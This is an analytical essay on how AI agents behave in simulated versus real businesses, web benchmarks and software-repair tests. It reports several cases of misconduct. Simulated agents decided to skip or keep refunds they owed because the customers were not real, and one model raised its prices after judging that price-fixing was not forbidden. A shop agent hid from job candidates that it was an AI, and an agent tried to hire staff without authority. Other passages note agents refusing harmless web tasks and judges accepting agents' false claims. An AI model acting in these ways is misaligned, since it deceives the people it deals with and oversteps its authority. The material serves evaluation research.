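An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash was delighted and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference. If the price had risen to 80 cents, for example, the shop would have owed him 400 × $0.15 = $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958 that prohibits trading in onion futures. Cash then cancelled the deal. (The Act refers to contracts made under the rules of a board of trade, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't reach a bargain struck on Slack. The agents never got as far as that question.)

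In the other incident, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that this was below California's minimum wage, then $16.50, and that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

If Vending-Bench had allowed these deals, it would have recorded the onions as a small gain or loss and the guard as a cheap expense. In the office, the agents learned about the law only because someone who knew it happened to be reading the channel. This check was rather haphazard, but it worked twice. A designer who had never heard of the Onion Futures Act could not have included that law in a simulation.

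Designers can build simple institutions into a replica, but agents may then respond to the simulation's rules instead of the law. Vending-Bench Arena, the version in which several agents compete, has a tool for reporting rivals for unfair behaviour. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, but in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for fixing prices, noted that the rules didn't seem to forbid this, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

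Such rules matter daily once agents have human staff. The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm passed a check by Sweden's labour inspectors, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Its agent still kept messaging baristas on their days off, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that the agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop chose not to tell some job candidates it was an AI when it thought this would put them off.

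### Reporters, shoppers and listeners

After Anthropic's employees lost interest in fooling Claudius, the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses that served a less specialised public.

| Business | Customers | What they tried | Money | How the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated buyers | Buying at the set price, demanding refunds | Up to $11,182, from $500 | Paid dishonest suppliers, lost track of plans |
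| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic employees | Discounts, metal cubes | Lost money | Sold below cost |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic employees in three cities | Odd contracts, false claims | Few loss-making weeks | Agreed to deals it had no right to make |
| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Reporters | Getting goods for nothing | Ruined, from $1,000 | Ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish |
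| San Francisco shop | The public | Mostly ordinary shopping | Doing poorly by summer 2026 | Muddled staff schedules, ordered too much |
| Stockholm café | The public | A 99 per cent discount, free food for publicity | Lost 6,000 in a few months (currency not stated) | Ordered useless stock, forgot the bread |
| Radio stations | Listeners and advertisers | Song requests, advertising deals | Spent income as it arrived | Played an offensive song, saved nothing |

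At the newspaper, one agent ran the machine and another acted as its chief executive, much like Claudius and Cash. Futurism describes the purchases that led to their failure. Results at Anthropic's office had improved steadily over several months, but a new set of determined customers at the newspaper quickly reversed those gains. This suggests that some of the office's improvement came from its customers calming down.

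The shop, Andon Market, opened in 2026 with $100,000, a three-year lease and a Claude-based agent called Luna. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders in the shop's first two weeks. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

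Andon Labs opened the Stockholm café in mid-April with an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini. Mona was good at utilities and permits, but much worse at catering. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, when the staff objected, suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and on the 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. By early May the café had taken just over $5,700, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), and had less than $5,000 left. Financial Radars, citing the Associated Press, puts the original budget at more than $21,000 and says much of it went on one-time set-up costs.

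Mistakes like these depend on physical facts that a vending simulation doesn't need to represent, such as whether the kitchen has a stove. A simulated café could include an equipment list, which the agent would presumably consult. Mona had difficulty because nobody had written down everything a cook would see on walking in.

The radio agents could broadcast whatever they liked and were supposed to make money. Listeners seemed to prefer the station run by Claude, though Petersson can't say whether they liked the music it chose or its lively exchanges with them. A company sent $250 for an advertising slot, and the agent accepted the offer. But the agents spent money on new songs and other things as soon as it came in, and Petersson saw hardly any long-term investment.

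Newer agents are harder to fool. In August 2025, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* described people who copied a staff member's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo in June 2026, one of them forged a letter from a hotel, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo struggled with the number of requests. Lichtenberg recounts that it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. At the Stockholm café, GPT-5.5 has since replaced Gemini, which had readily granted the 99 per cent discount. When an influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, GPT-5.5 refused outright. That may have been too strict, although nobody knows whether the publicity would have brought in enough money to cover the cost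 of the free item.

### What the second simulation learned

Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from the real deployments, according to Epoch AI. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat the agent. Deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The agent has to negotiate and check up on people, whereas in the first version placing a sensible order was usually enough.

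Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to the simulation's fraudulent suppliers as the older Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. A simulation with only honest suppliers would not have shown the difference in losses to fraud. Because the simulation can be rerun, the researchers could also look for causes. When they reduced how much Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, its score rose. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to summarise its past more often, so it forgot more.

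The list of additions doesn't include customers who wheedle for discounts, impersonate staff or claim that their whole department has voted for something. Such customers did most of the damage in the offices, and they are much harder to simulate, because a language model told to play a scheming customer is limited to the tricks it can generate, while the people in the offices kept inventing new ones.

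*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reasoned that it could skip a refund it owed because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It was right that no real customer would lose money, so the episode is little evidence of how it would treat a real customer with a faulty product. The model might cheat whenever it gets the chance, or it might treat people fairly and have reasoned this way only because no real people were involved. Awareness of being in a simulation undermines tests of honesty more than tests of stock-keeping, because the agent still has to order the right number of cans whether or not the customers are real.

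In the live shops, Claudius and Cash gave refunds far too freely, whereas in the simulation Opus 4.6 promised a customer $3.50 and then decided to keep the money. The simulated agents also had instructions to maximise a bank balance and ran on later models, so the setting may not explain the difference. Giving one model the same faulty product and complaint in both settings would test this more directly.

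### What is hard to learn from a real shop

Each live business is a single run, while Vending-Bench averages five runs, which is still not many. If Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, had happened to hire a barista with catering experience, the barista might have stopped the egg order, and the café's first month would have looked more competent.

People also help the agents, which makes their results look better. Andon Labs found that none of its seven vending machines had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, even though its staff intervened regularly. In one office, an agent announced a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It accepted $40 for orders that would have cost about $493,345 to fill. After a customer asked whether this was financially sound, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Human reviewers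 also have to approve purchases, so no customer received a MacBook for $5. These safeguards are sensible, but cancelling the orders removed the consequences of the agent's decision, much as resetting a simulation would.

The larger businesses have similar support. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of Andon Market's shop agent, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and turning to its human "Board" when a tool breaks or it can't decide on a strategy. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so an incompetent agent can't leave them without wages. An owner without a parent company to provide this support would have had a harder time.

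The customers were also unusual. The first machines stood in the offices of AI companies, where Andon Labs typically saw several attempts a day to trick each agent. These attempts are excellent for finding weaknesses, but the company acknowledges that they make the tests somewhat less realistic. Customers in an accountant's office might have bought snacks without trying to trick the agent.

Petersson told Lichtenberg that the vending machine at Anthropic ran so well after six months that it became boring, and that he now doubts humans could do much better. His company has not published accounts that would let an outsider check this. His doubt is also hard to reconcile with the company's estimate that, in the simulation, a strong human strategy would make several times as much as the best model. Skill may make little difference in running a real office fridge, or one of the two judgments may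 be wrong.

The café shows how difficult a live comparison can be. Gemini lost money, Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, and results seemed to improve. But Gemini had managed the opening, when newspapers were writing about the café and curious visitors came, which probably raised its sales. GPT-5.5 took over once that publicity had faded, which would make its improvement more impressive. However, it also had the advantage of inheriting trained staff, contracts, permits and presumably supplies. Petersson himself says that the setting is too messy to tell. Even without fixed costs, which his chart leaves out, the café's cumulative result was still negative after the change.

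Alternating the two models weekly, with a coin toss to decide which went first, would make it a little easier to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the publicity, though each model would still inherit the other's orders and promises.

### No sales while the door was shut

GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake with the café's records. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café had no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

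For each hour h, the records show

recorded sales(h) = demand(h) × open(h)

where open(h) is 1 if the café is open and 0 if it is shut. When open(h) is 0, recorded sales are 0 whatever the demand. There might have been forty people who wanted coffee at seven in the morning, or none, and the records would look identical. The agent's own schedule had produced the pattern that it then took as evidence for the schedule.

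The question of when to open doesn't arise in Vending-Bench, because a vending machine never closes. An agent could run the simulated machine well for a year without anyone discovering that it makes this error. The error came up in the café because someone asked an ordinary question about the business. It is also easier to correct in a live business than from the business's records. The café can open early for two weeks and count the customers, although the first few mornings will understate demand until people learn that it is open.

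### Forking a radio station

An incident at a radio station led Andon Labs to try combining the two approaches. A listener asked the station run by Gemini for a song closely associated with Nazi marches in the Second World War, and the agent played it. One incident was enough to prove that this could happen, but not to show how often Gemini would do it or whether other models would. Petersson notes that he can't set up a million radio stations to find out.

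So the company made an environment fork of the station. The method works like this:

1. Choose a moment in the real operation, such as the point just before the request.
2. Copy the environment, with the agent's accumulated history of messages and decisions.
3. Run the copy apart from the real station, which carries on broadcasting.
4. Give the copied agent the request and record what it does. If the test continues, simulated responses replace those of the real world.
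5. Return to the copied moment and repeat, or put another model in charge.

Andon Labs ran 25 trials for each model. xAI's Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 per cent of its trials, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in slightly more than half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. In some trials, Gemini's reasoning included the song's history and the need to be careful, but the agent still played it. Gemini would have done well on a test that only measured whether it could recognise the song as offensive.

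With 25 trials, the gap between Grok and the two models that refused is far too large to be luck. But the models that refused every time could still play the song occasionally. A model that would play it 5 per cent of the time has a 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent, chance of refusing 25 times in a row. And because the trials repeat one request at one point in one station's history, they don't show how often a station would broadcast something offensive in a year, which depends on what listeners ask for and how they phrase it.

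Forking has an advantage for the first decision. If the copy is complete, the agent receives the same input as the live agent would, so nothing in that input can reveal that the world has changed. The same model will respond with the same probabilities as it would live. The ChatGPT test by Williams and colleagues, which stopped after a single reply, relies on the same advantage. Petersson reports that forks greatly reduce simulation awareness, especially in the first few turns. As of early October 2026, however, Andon Labs does not appear to have published a technical account of the method or measurements that would support this.

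This argument applies fully only to the model that was running the station. When Opus 4.8 takes over Gemini's station, it reads a history of choices that it might not have made. If the earlier DJ had always played whatever listeners wanted, reading that history might make a new model more likely to do the same. And a station that Opus 4.8 had run from the start might have attracted different listeners, who would have asked for different songs. The fork therefore shows what each model does when it takes over this station at this moment, which isn't enough to establish which model is the safest DJ.

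### When the copy drifts

A copy starts to diverge from reality as soon as the agent's next decision depends on someone else's response. The radio test needed no simulated replies, because the agent either played the song or didn't, but a test of whether an agent can turn the café around would need thousands of them.

Suppose the agent in a forked café asks the bakery for a lower price. The program that plays the bakery can read the earlier emails, which may mention the days when the café ordered far too much bread or none. It has no way to find out how annoyed the baker is, or that another café has just offered to take the same loaves. If the program grants a discount the real baker would have refused, the agent will have more cash, order more stock and set different prices, and the discount will affect each later decision.

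The errors can accumulate quickly. If each simulated reply had a 5 per cent chance of sending the run somewhere the real business would not have gone, about 60 per cent of runs would still be realistic after 10 replies, and only 8 per cent after 50. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real errors would sometimes cancel out or not matter. But the example shows why a fork might be excellent for predicting the result of one decision and poor for predicting a quarter's profits.

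A fork can also be wrong from the beginning, because a copy of a physical business contains only what somebody recorded. When Vendo noted purchases it hadn't made, its notes no longer matched the stockroom. A copy made then, with simulated shelves based on the notes, would have included the missing items, and the agent would have easily passed the test it nearly failed. A radio station is easier to copy because its songs, messages and schedule are already digital.

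On stage, Petersson demonstrated a fork of the San Francisco shop that he had made just before his talk. He asked the agents on Slack whether they thought they were in a simulation, and one replied that it was running a very real shop. He then demanded that they run a command that deletes everything on a computer, and an agent refused. Petersson takes the first answer as a sign that the agents didn't suspect a simulation, but it is weak evidence, since an agent may call its shop real simply because its instructions describe it that way. Both tests also covered only immediate responses, not how the copied shop would behave after a simulated month.

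Andon Labs is unusually well placed to measure the drift, because the original business keeps running after it is copied. The company could have the same model run both, and compare the simulated customers' and suppliers' replies with the real ones for as long as the two agents make the same choices. Once their choices differ, the real business can no longer be used to check what should have happened in the copy.

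For some questions, the history doesn't help even at the start. A researcher could fork the Stockholm café and let the agent open at six in the morning, but the café's records contain no early customers on which to base the simulated ones. If the program treated the absence of early customers in the records as an absence of demand, nobody would come, and GPT-5.5's mistake would look correct in the fork.

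## Web agents on copied sites and on the live web

A website should be easier to copy than a physical place such as a café, because it is entirely digital. Researchers can copy the pages and much of the software, but they have more trouble reproducing changing content, outside services such as payments, and site owners' resistance to automated visitors. Developers have tested web agents, which operate a browser for a user, on both copied sites and the live web, though usually with different tasks.

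### Saved pages, working copies and live sites

Tests that use saved pages take the fewest resources to run. Mind2Web, released in 2023, has 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites. The agent sees a saved page and predicts the next action. This is a log replay, so the agent can only follow the recorded path, as Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). If the person who was recorded used the search box, an agent that prefers to browse by category can't continue, because nobody saved the category pages.

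A working copy of a website lets the agent choose its own way through the site. *WebArena* (2023) describes the most widely used example, a group of sites that includes a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites run on the researchers' own machines and use open-source software that many real sites run on, with data imported from real sites. In one of the 812 tasks, the agent looks up art museums in Pittsburgh, finds them on the map, plans an efficient route and writes it into a project's README file. The agent can buy or delete anything because the researchers can reset the sites afterwards. But each site takes a lot of work to build, so WebArena has only a handful.

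Tests on live sites offer far more variety than tests on copied sites, but researchers have far less control over them. WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon and Google Maps. Most of the tasks involve finding information, because the costs would soon add up if the agent made real purchases.

### What a copied site leaves out

WebArena runs offline partly to avoid bot checks and unpredictable changes, which make it hard to compare agents fairly. A working web agent has to deal with both. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes another set of copied sites and notes that they lack changing content, personal recommendations, links to outside services and pages that load piece by piece. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) also mention pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, and argue that clean copies make agents look more robust than they are.

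| On the live web | In a typical copy | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Content and layout change, and vary by user and region | Everyone gets the same fixed pages | An agent that relies on a familiar layout |
| Pages load slowly or return errors | Pages load reliably | An agent that gives up after one error |
| Pop-ups and cookie notices cover the page | Nothing gets in the way | An agent that clicks on whatever appears |
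| Sites check for bots | Every visitor gets in | An agent that real sites would turn away |
| Banks and other companies handle payments | The shop accepts any order | A declined card or a request for a code |
| Owners block, ban or redesign | Nobody is watching | A method that works only until owners notice it |

Copies also have defects that the originals lack. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes a project in which AI coding agents rebuild real sites and volunteers check the results. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. On such a copy, an agent may fail at a task it could complete on the real site. Other defects make the task too easy, such as when a copied shop stocks only the product the agent is supposed to find.

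### Online-Mind2Web and the "illusion of progress"

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90 per cent on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy. They tested a simple agent that searched Google and opened a result to look for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. It completed 51 per cent of a sample of 100 tasks.

They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites. Most of the tasks came from Mind2Web and a later live version of it, and the researchers wrote 75 new ones. They excluded vague or obsolete tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The simple search agent completed only 22 per cent of a sample of these tasks.

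The researchers ran six more capable agents, starting each on the relevant site and telling it not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 per cent. The other four scored between 28.0 and 30.7 per cent, and the best of those was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Browser Use, which had a reported score of about 90 per cent on WebVoyager, completed 30.0 per cent.

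The "illusion of progress" in the paper's title refers to this drop. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop can't be a sim-to-real gap. Xue and colleagues attribute it to WebVoyager's easy tasks and to its automatic judge, which often accepted false claims in agents' final answers about what they had done.

Their own automatic judge, WebJudge, uses a language model to list the task's requirements, select the relevant screenshots, and decide from these and the agent's actions whether the task succeeded. It does not use the agent's final answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, its verdicts matched human ones on 85.7 per cent of runs. The success rates it produced differed from those of human graders by only 3.8 points on average, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The difference can be much larger for a single agent. According to *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker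 of published scores run by the company Steel, Yutori's Navigator scored 78.7 per cent with human graders and 64.7 per cent with WebJudge.

Scores have since risen greatly. On the human-graded leaderboard in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, Hark's Handoff scores 97.67 per cent (293 of the 300 tasks) and a newer version of Navigator scores 97.3 per cent. Careerflow is the benchmark's official partner for human grading and charges $3,500 to grade a full set of runs. Developers run their own agents and submit the recordings, so graders can confirm that the tasks succeeded but may not be able to tell how many attempts the developer made.

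Independent test results are out of date. Princeton has stopped adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, where the top score is 42.33 per cent, for SeeAct with GPT-5.

### ClawBench and the last click

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested agents on tasks that would change something on a live site, such as buying a product, booking an appointment or applying for a job. There are 153 tasks on 144 platforms. To avoid real orders and applications, the researchers block the final request:

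1. A person does the task, and the researchers identify the request from the browser that would commit it, including the fields it must contain.
2. The agent works on the live site. Searches, logins and form-filling go through normally.
3. When the browser tries to send the committing request, the researchers' software records the contents and blocks it.
4. A language model compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's, and passes or fails the agent.

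The software stopped the right request in every human run and never blocked ordinary navigation. But it blocks only one known request per task, so if an agent posted a review elsewhere on the site, the review would appear. The researchers therefore left out tasks with irreversible steps along the way. They also excluded sites that require a phone code or an identity check.

ClawBench therefore runs on live sites only up to the last click, so it leaves out what could happen afterwards, such as a bank declining the card or a shop finding that the item has sold out.

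Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3 per cent of the tasks, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1 per cent and GLM-5 with 24.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 per cent. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but human graders gave it a slightly higher score, 34.6 per cent.

Bot checks stopped some runs. Agents typed unnaturally and didn't move the mouse as people do, which may make them easier to detect. Some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, and many reached the final confirmation but didn't press the button. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and averaged 13 actions per task, far fewer than the better models.

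Not all of these failures show a lack of ability. A run generally fails if a site blocks the agent, so the score depends partly on which visitors the sites allow. Counting blocked runs as failures is reasonable for telling users whether the agent will finish the job, but less so for comparing models. An agent also fails if it stops before placing an order, although some users would prefer it to check with them before spending their money.

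### Why these scores don't measure the sim-to-real gap

Zhang and colleagues report that the models scored far lower on ClawBench than on WebArena and similar benchmarks, and conclude that strong results on those benchmarks don't transfer to everyday tasks on live sites. They may well be right, but the tasks differed too, so the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from the live web.

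The judge changed as well, and often the software around the model.

Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of look-ups and 30 per cent of purchases on both copied and live sites. If a benchmark of copied sites contains 80 per cent look-ups and 20 per cent purchases, the agent scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. If a live benchmark contains 20 per cent look-ups and 80 per cent purchases, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 per cent. The whole 36-point difference comes from the mix of tasks rather than a sim-to-real gap.

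Comparing published scores from copied and live sites can be misleading. In July 2026, the best results Steel listed were 74.3 per cent on WebArena, which uses copied sites, and 98.5 per cent on WebVoyager and 33.3 per cent on ClawBench, which use live ones. The live web would seem 24 points easier than a copy if WebArena were compared with WebVoyager, but 41 points harder if it were compared with ClawBench.

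Changing the tasks, the software or the judge can also have large effects:

- **Tasks, software and judge.** Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, report that GPT-5.4 completed 86.7 per cent of Online-Mind2Web's tasks according to the automatic judge. The same model scored 6.5 per cent on ClawBench, although both benchmarks use live sites.
- **Software alone.** Webwright lets the model write programs that control the browser. On Odysseys, a set of long tasks that span several live sites, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.5 to 60.1 per cent.
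- **Judge alone.** In figures that Xue and colleagues cite for a sample of WebArena runs, Claude 3.7 succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time according to people and 30.8 per cent according to the benchmark's own rules.

Only a paired test would isolate the effect of the live environment. Without one, researchers can keep the tasks the same and add features of the live web to the copied site one at a time.

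### WAREX: the same tasks with faults added

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) takes this second approach by putting a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work. The site, the tasks and the agent's code stay the same.

One study tested three benchmarks, each with its own agent running on GPT-4o. One of them, REAL, consists of copies of well-known sites, such as an imitation of Amazon called Omnizon. A second round of tests added an instruction telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

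| Success rate (%) | WebArena (copies) | REAL (copies) | WebVoyager (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, with instruction | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, with instruction | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

Network errors removed between 70 and 95 per cent of the agents' successes. The agents often declared the task impossible instead of refreshing the page, as a person would. On WebVoyager, one added instruction restored almost the whole score, so the fault had exposed a bad habit more than a lack of skill. The instruction helped much less on WebArena and didn't help at all with REAL's network errors. (REAL has only 112 tasks, so its fall from 17.0 to 4.5 per cent is a fall from 19 successes to 5.)

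These drops don't measure the sim-to-real gap either, because the researchers chose when faults occurred. The effect on real use depends on how often agents encounter such faults. If a network error like the one in the test affected one task in 20 (an invented rate), the WebArena score would fall from 12.4 to 12.0 per cent (0.95 × 12.4 + 0.05 × 3.7). A severe fault may therefore hardly affect the average if it is rare.

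A fault added to a copy can also have a larger effect than it would on a live site. Delayed scripts made hardly any difference on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but did more damage on the copies, where each script matters more.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at recovering and harder to mislead. When the researchers added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked on it in 97.3 per cent of tasks.

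### Zoo: connecting the copied sites

Another response to the criticism of copied sites is to build better ones. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* presents Zoo, a simulated web in which email, shops, identity management, collaborative tools and web analytics run on one network. *MUZZLE* (2026), which uses Zoo to test attacks on agents, contrasts it with WebArena, whose sites don't interact with each other. In WebArena, only the agent can carry a fact from Wikipedia to the map. Zoo's services run in separate containers but can communicate and share state. According to *MUZZLE*, Zoo also makes pages up to 16 times lighter, so researchers can run more tests on the same machines.

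Ordinary tasks often cross from one service to another. Someone who books a table may need to open a confirmation email, and someone who forgets a password will need to open a reset email, but these emails never arrive when a copied site is isolated from other services.

Zoo's developers claim that it supports realistic workflows and, unlike the open web, lets researchers inspect everything the services store and return the whole network to exactly the same starting state. Both features are valuable in security tests. If a malicious message gets an agent to forward somebody's private email, researchers can find the forwarded copy in the mail server instead of guessing from screenshots. They can then reset the network and replay the attack with one word of the message changed.

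Zoo's developers describe their own evaluations as proofs of concept. The evaluations show that Zoo can run such tests, but not that agents act there as they would on the web. Zoo's connected services also come without the people who would use them. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) used Zoo's forum and webmail to study attacks, but had to add six sites, four of them controlled by the attacker. It therefore tested only attacks that the researchers had thought of.

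In WebForge, one program builds a site and another adds some of the missing clutter, including pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays. WebHarbor focuses on breadth and on tasks that require logging in, with 153 rebuilt sites and 3,518 tasks. A small agent that its developers trained on these copies was competitive with leading open-source agents on live benchmarks. This is good evidence that some skills learned on copies carry over to the live web, even if the agent still does worse there.

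### What live testing costs

Tasks on the live web go out of date. About two years after Mind2Web appeared, Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47 per cent no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace obsolete tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will come from slightly different tests.

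Some questions are almost impossible to grade on a live site. *WebChoreArena* (2025) has tasks that involve collecting large amounts of information from many pages. It uses WebArena's copied sites because product listings and review counts on real sites change too often for a stored answer to stay correct.

Results on the live web are also hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues note that sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and vary by region. The researchers save video, screenshots and network traffic so that others can check what happened in each run, but nobody can repeat a run under the same conditions.

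In WebHarbor's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38 per cent of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, even though Xue and colleagues had excluded heavily protected sites. An agent that met the same blocks could score at most about 62 per cent. Agents that scored above 97 per cent must have met fewer blocks, found a way past them or attempted a version of the benchmark with different tasks. A browser's settings or the location of its internet connection might make the difference, in which case the leaderboard rankings partly reflect developers' access to websites.

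Live testing also burdens site owners, who pay for traffic that researchers would pay for if they ran a copy. ClawBench's eight models made 1,224 runs, and its software deliberately let page loads and analytics through. A shop would see customers who filled in every field and then left, which could distort its sales figures or briefly hold stock that someone else wanted. The numbers are tiny for a large retailer, but a small restaurant might notice them. If owners respond with stricter checks, these tests will have helped change the sites that later researchers use.

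### Has the gap narrowed?

On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live sites, the best human-graded score rose from 61.3 per cent in early 2025 to 97.67 per cent. Even a perfect score on copies of these sites would overstate the leading agent's ability on these tasks by only 2.33 points. This applies only to that agent, with whatever access it had, and the benchmark does not include the most heavily protected sites.

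It is much less clear whether the gap between copied and live sites has narrowed for purchases, bookings and applications. In July, ClawBench's best listed score was still the 33.3 per cent from its original paper. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the score may be unchanged only because nobody had submitted a newer result. Even a much higher score wouldn't show whether the gap had narrowed unless the same tasks were also run on copied sites.

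WebHarbor makes it practical to compare copied sites directly with live ones for simpler tasks, because it includes copies of WebVoyager's 15 sites that support that benchmark's 643 tasks. Its developers found that 22 per cent of the tasks had become outdated on the live sites, so an agent could attempt about 500 on both versions. To make the same comparison for purchases, researchers could copy some of ClawBench's sites and block the final request on both the copy and the original.

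## Software repair: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

ClawBench blocks an agent's last click, so no shop has to process the order. Coding benchmarks usually stop at a similar point, checking whether a repair works but not whether the software's maintainers would accept it. Researchers can measure how much this omission matters by showing the same repairs to maintainers afterwards.

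### How SWE-bench freezes a bug

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which records every earlier version. When somebody reports a bug, a developer writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch, often ask for changes, and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

SWE-bench consists of software bugs that have already been fixed. As Epoch AI describes it, the agent receives the bug report and the code from just before the fix, and writes its own patch. A program then runs two sets of tests, and the patch must pass both. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February. A fail-to-pass test might enter 29 February 2024 and expect the program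 to accept it, while a pass-to-pass test might check that the program still rejects 30 February.

The best-known version is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Willison counted 231 of these tasks from the web framework Django and the rest from eleven other projects.

SWE-bench runs a project's real code in a sandbox, so it reproduces the software very well, but it leaves out code review and later maintenance. No maintainer reads the patch, and nobody checks that it follows the project's conventions or updates the documentation. A patch that pastes the same forty lines into three files may pass every test, but the next developer will have to make every change to those lines three times.

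The benchmark also leaves out disagreement about what to fix. Every task comes from a bug whose fix the maintainers merged, so an agent never gets a request they would have turned down, for example because the reported behaviour was intentional. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes that five coding agents submitted to live projects. The unmerged fixes often had failing tests or were incomplete, but workflow and timing also played a part.

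### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI agents, describes a small comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). The 18 tasks came from two large projects and had taken the human developers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the developers' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar errors. Only one of the four had a fault in its main function.

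One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character. The maintainers' version assumes that its inputs have the right type, while the agent's version begins with three type checks. None of the 26 tests uses an input of the wrong type, so they can't show which design suits the project.

Four passing patches is a small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, METR would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding none among four. The judges also weren't maintainers of these projects.

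### Maintainers judge 296 patches

METR (2026) then ran a larger study on SWE-bench Verified with four active maintainers. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs software tests. They reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 bugs. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For each one, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

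The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 per cent, although all 47 pass the automatic tests. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' SWE-bench scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

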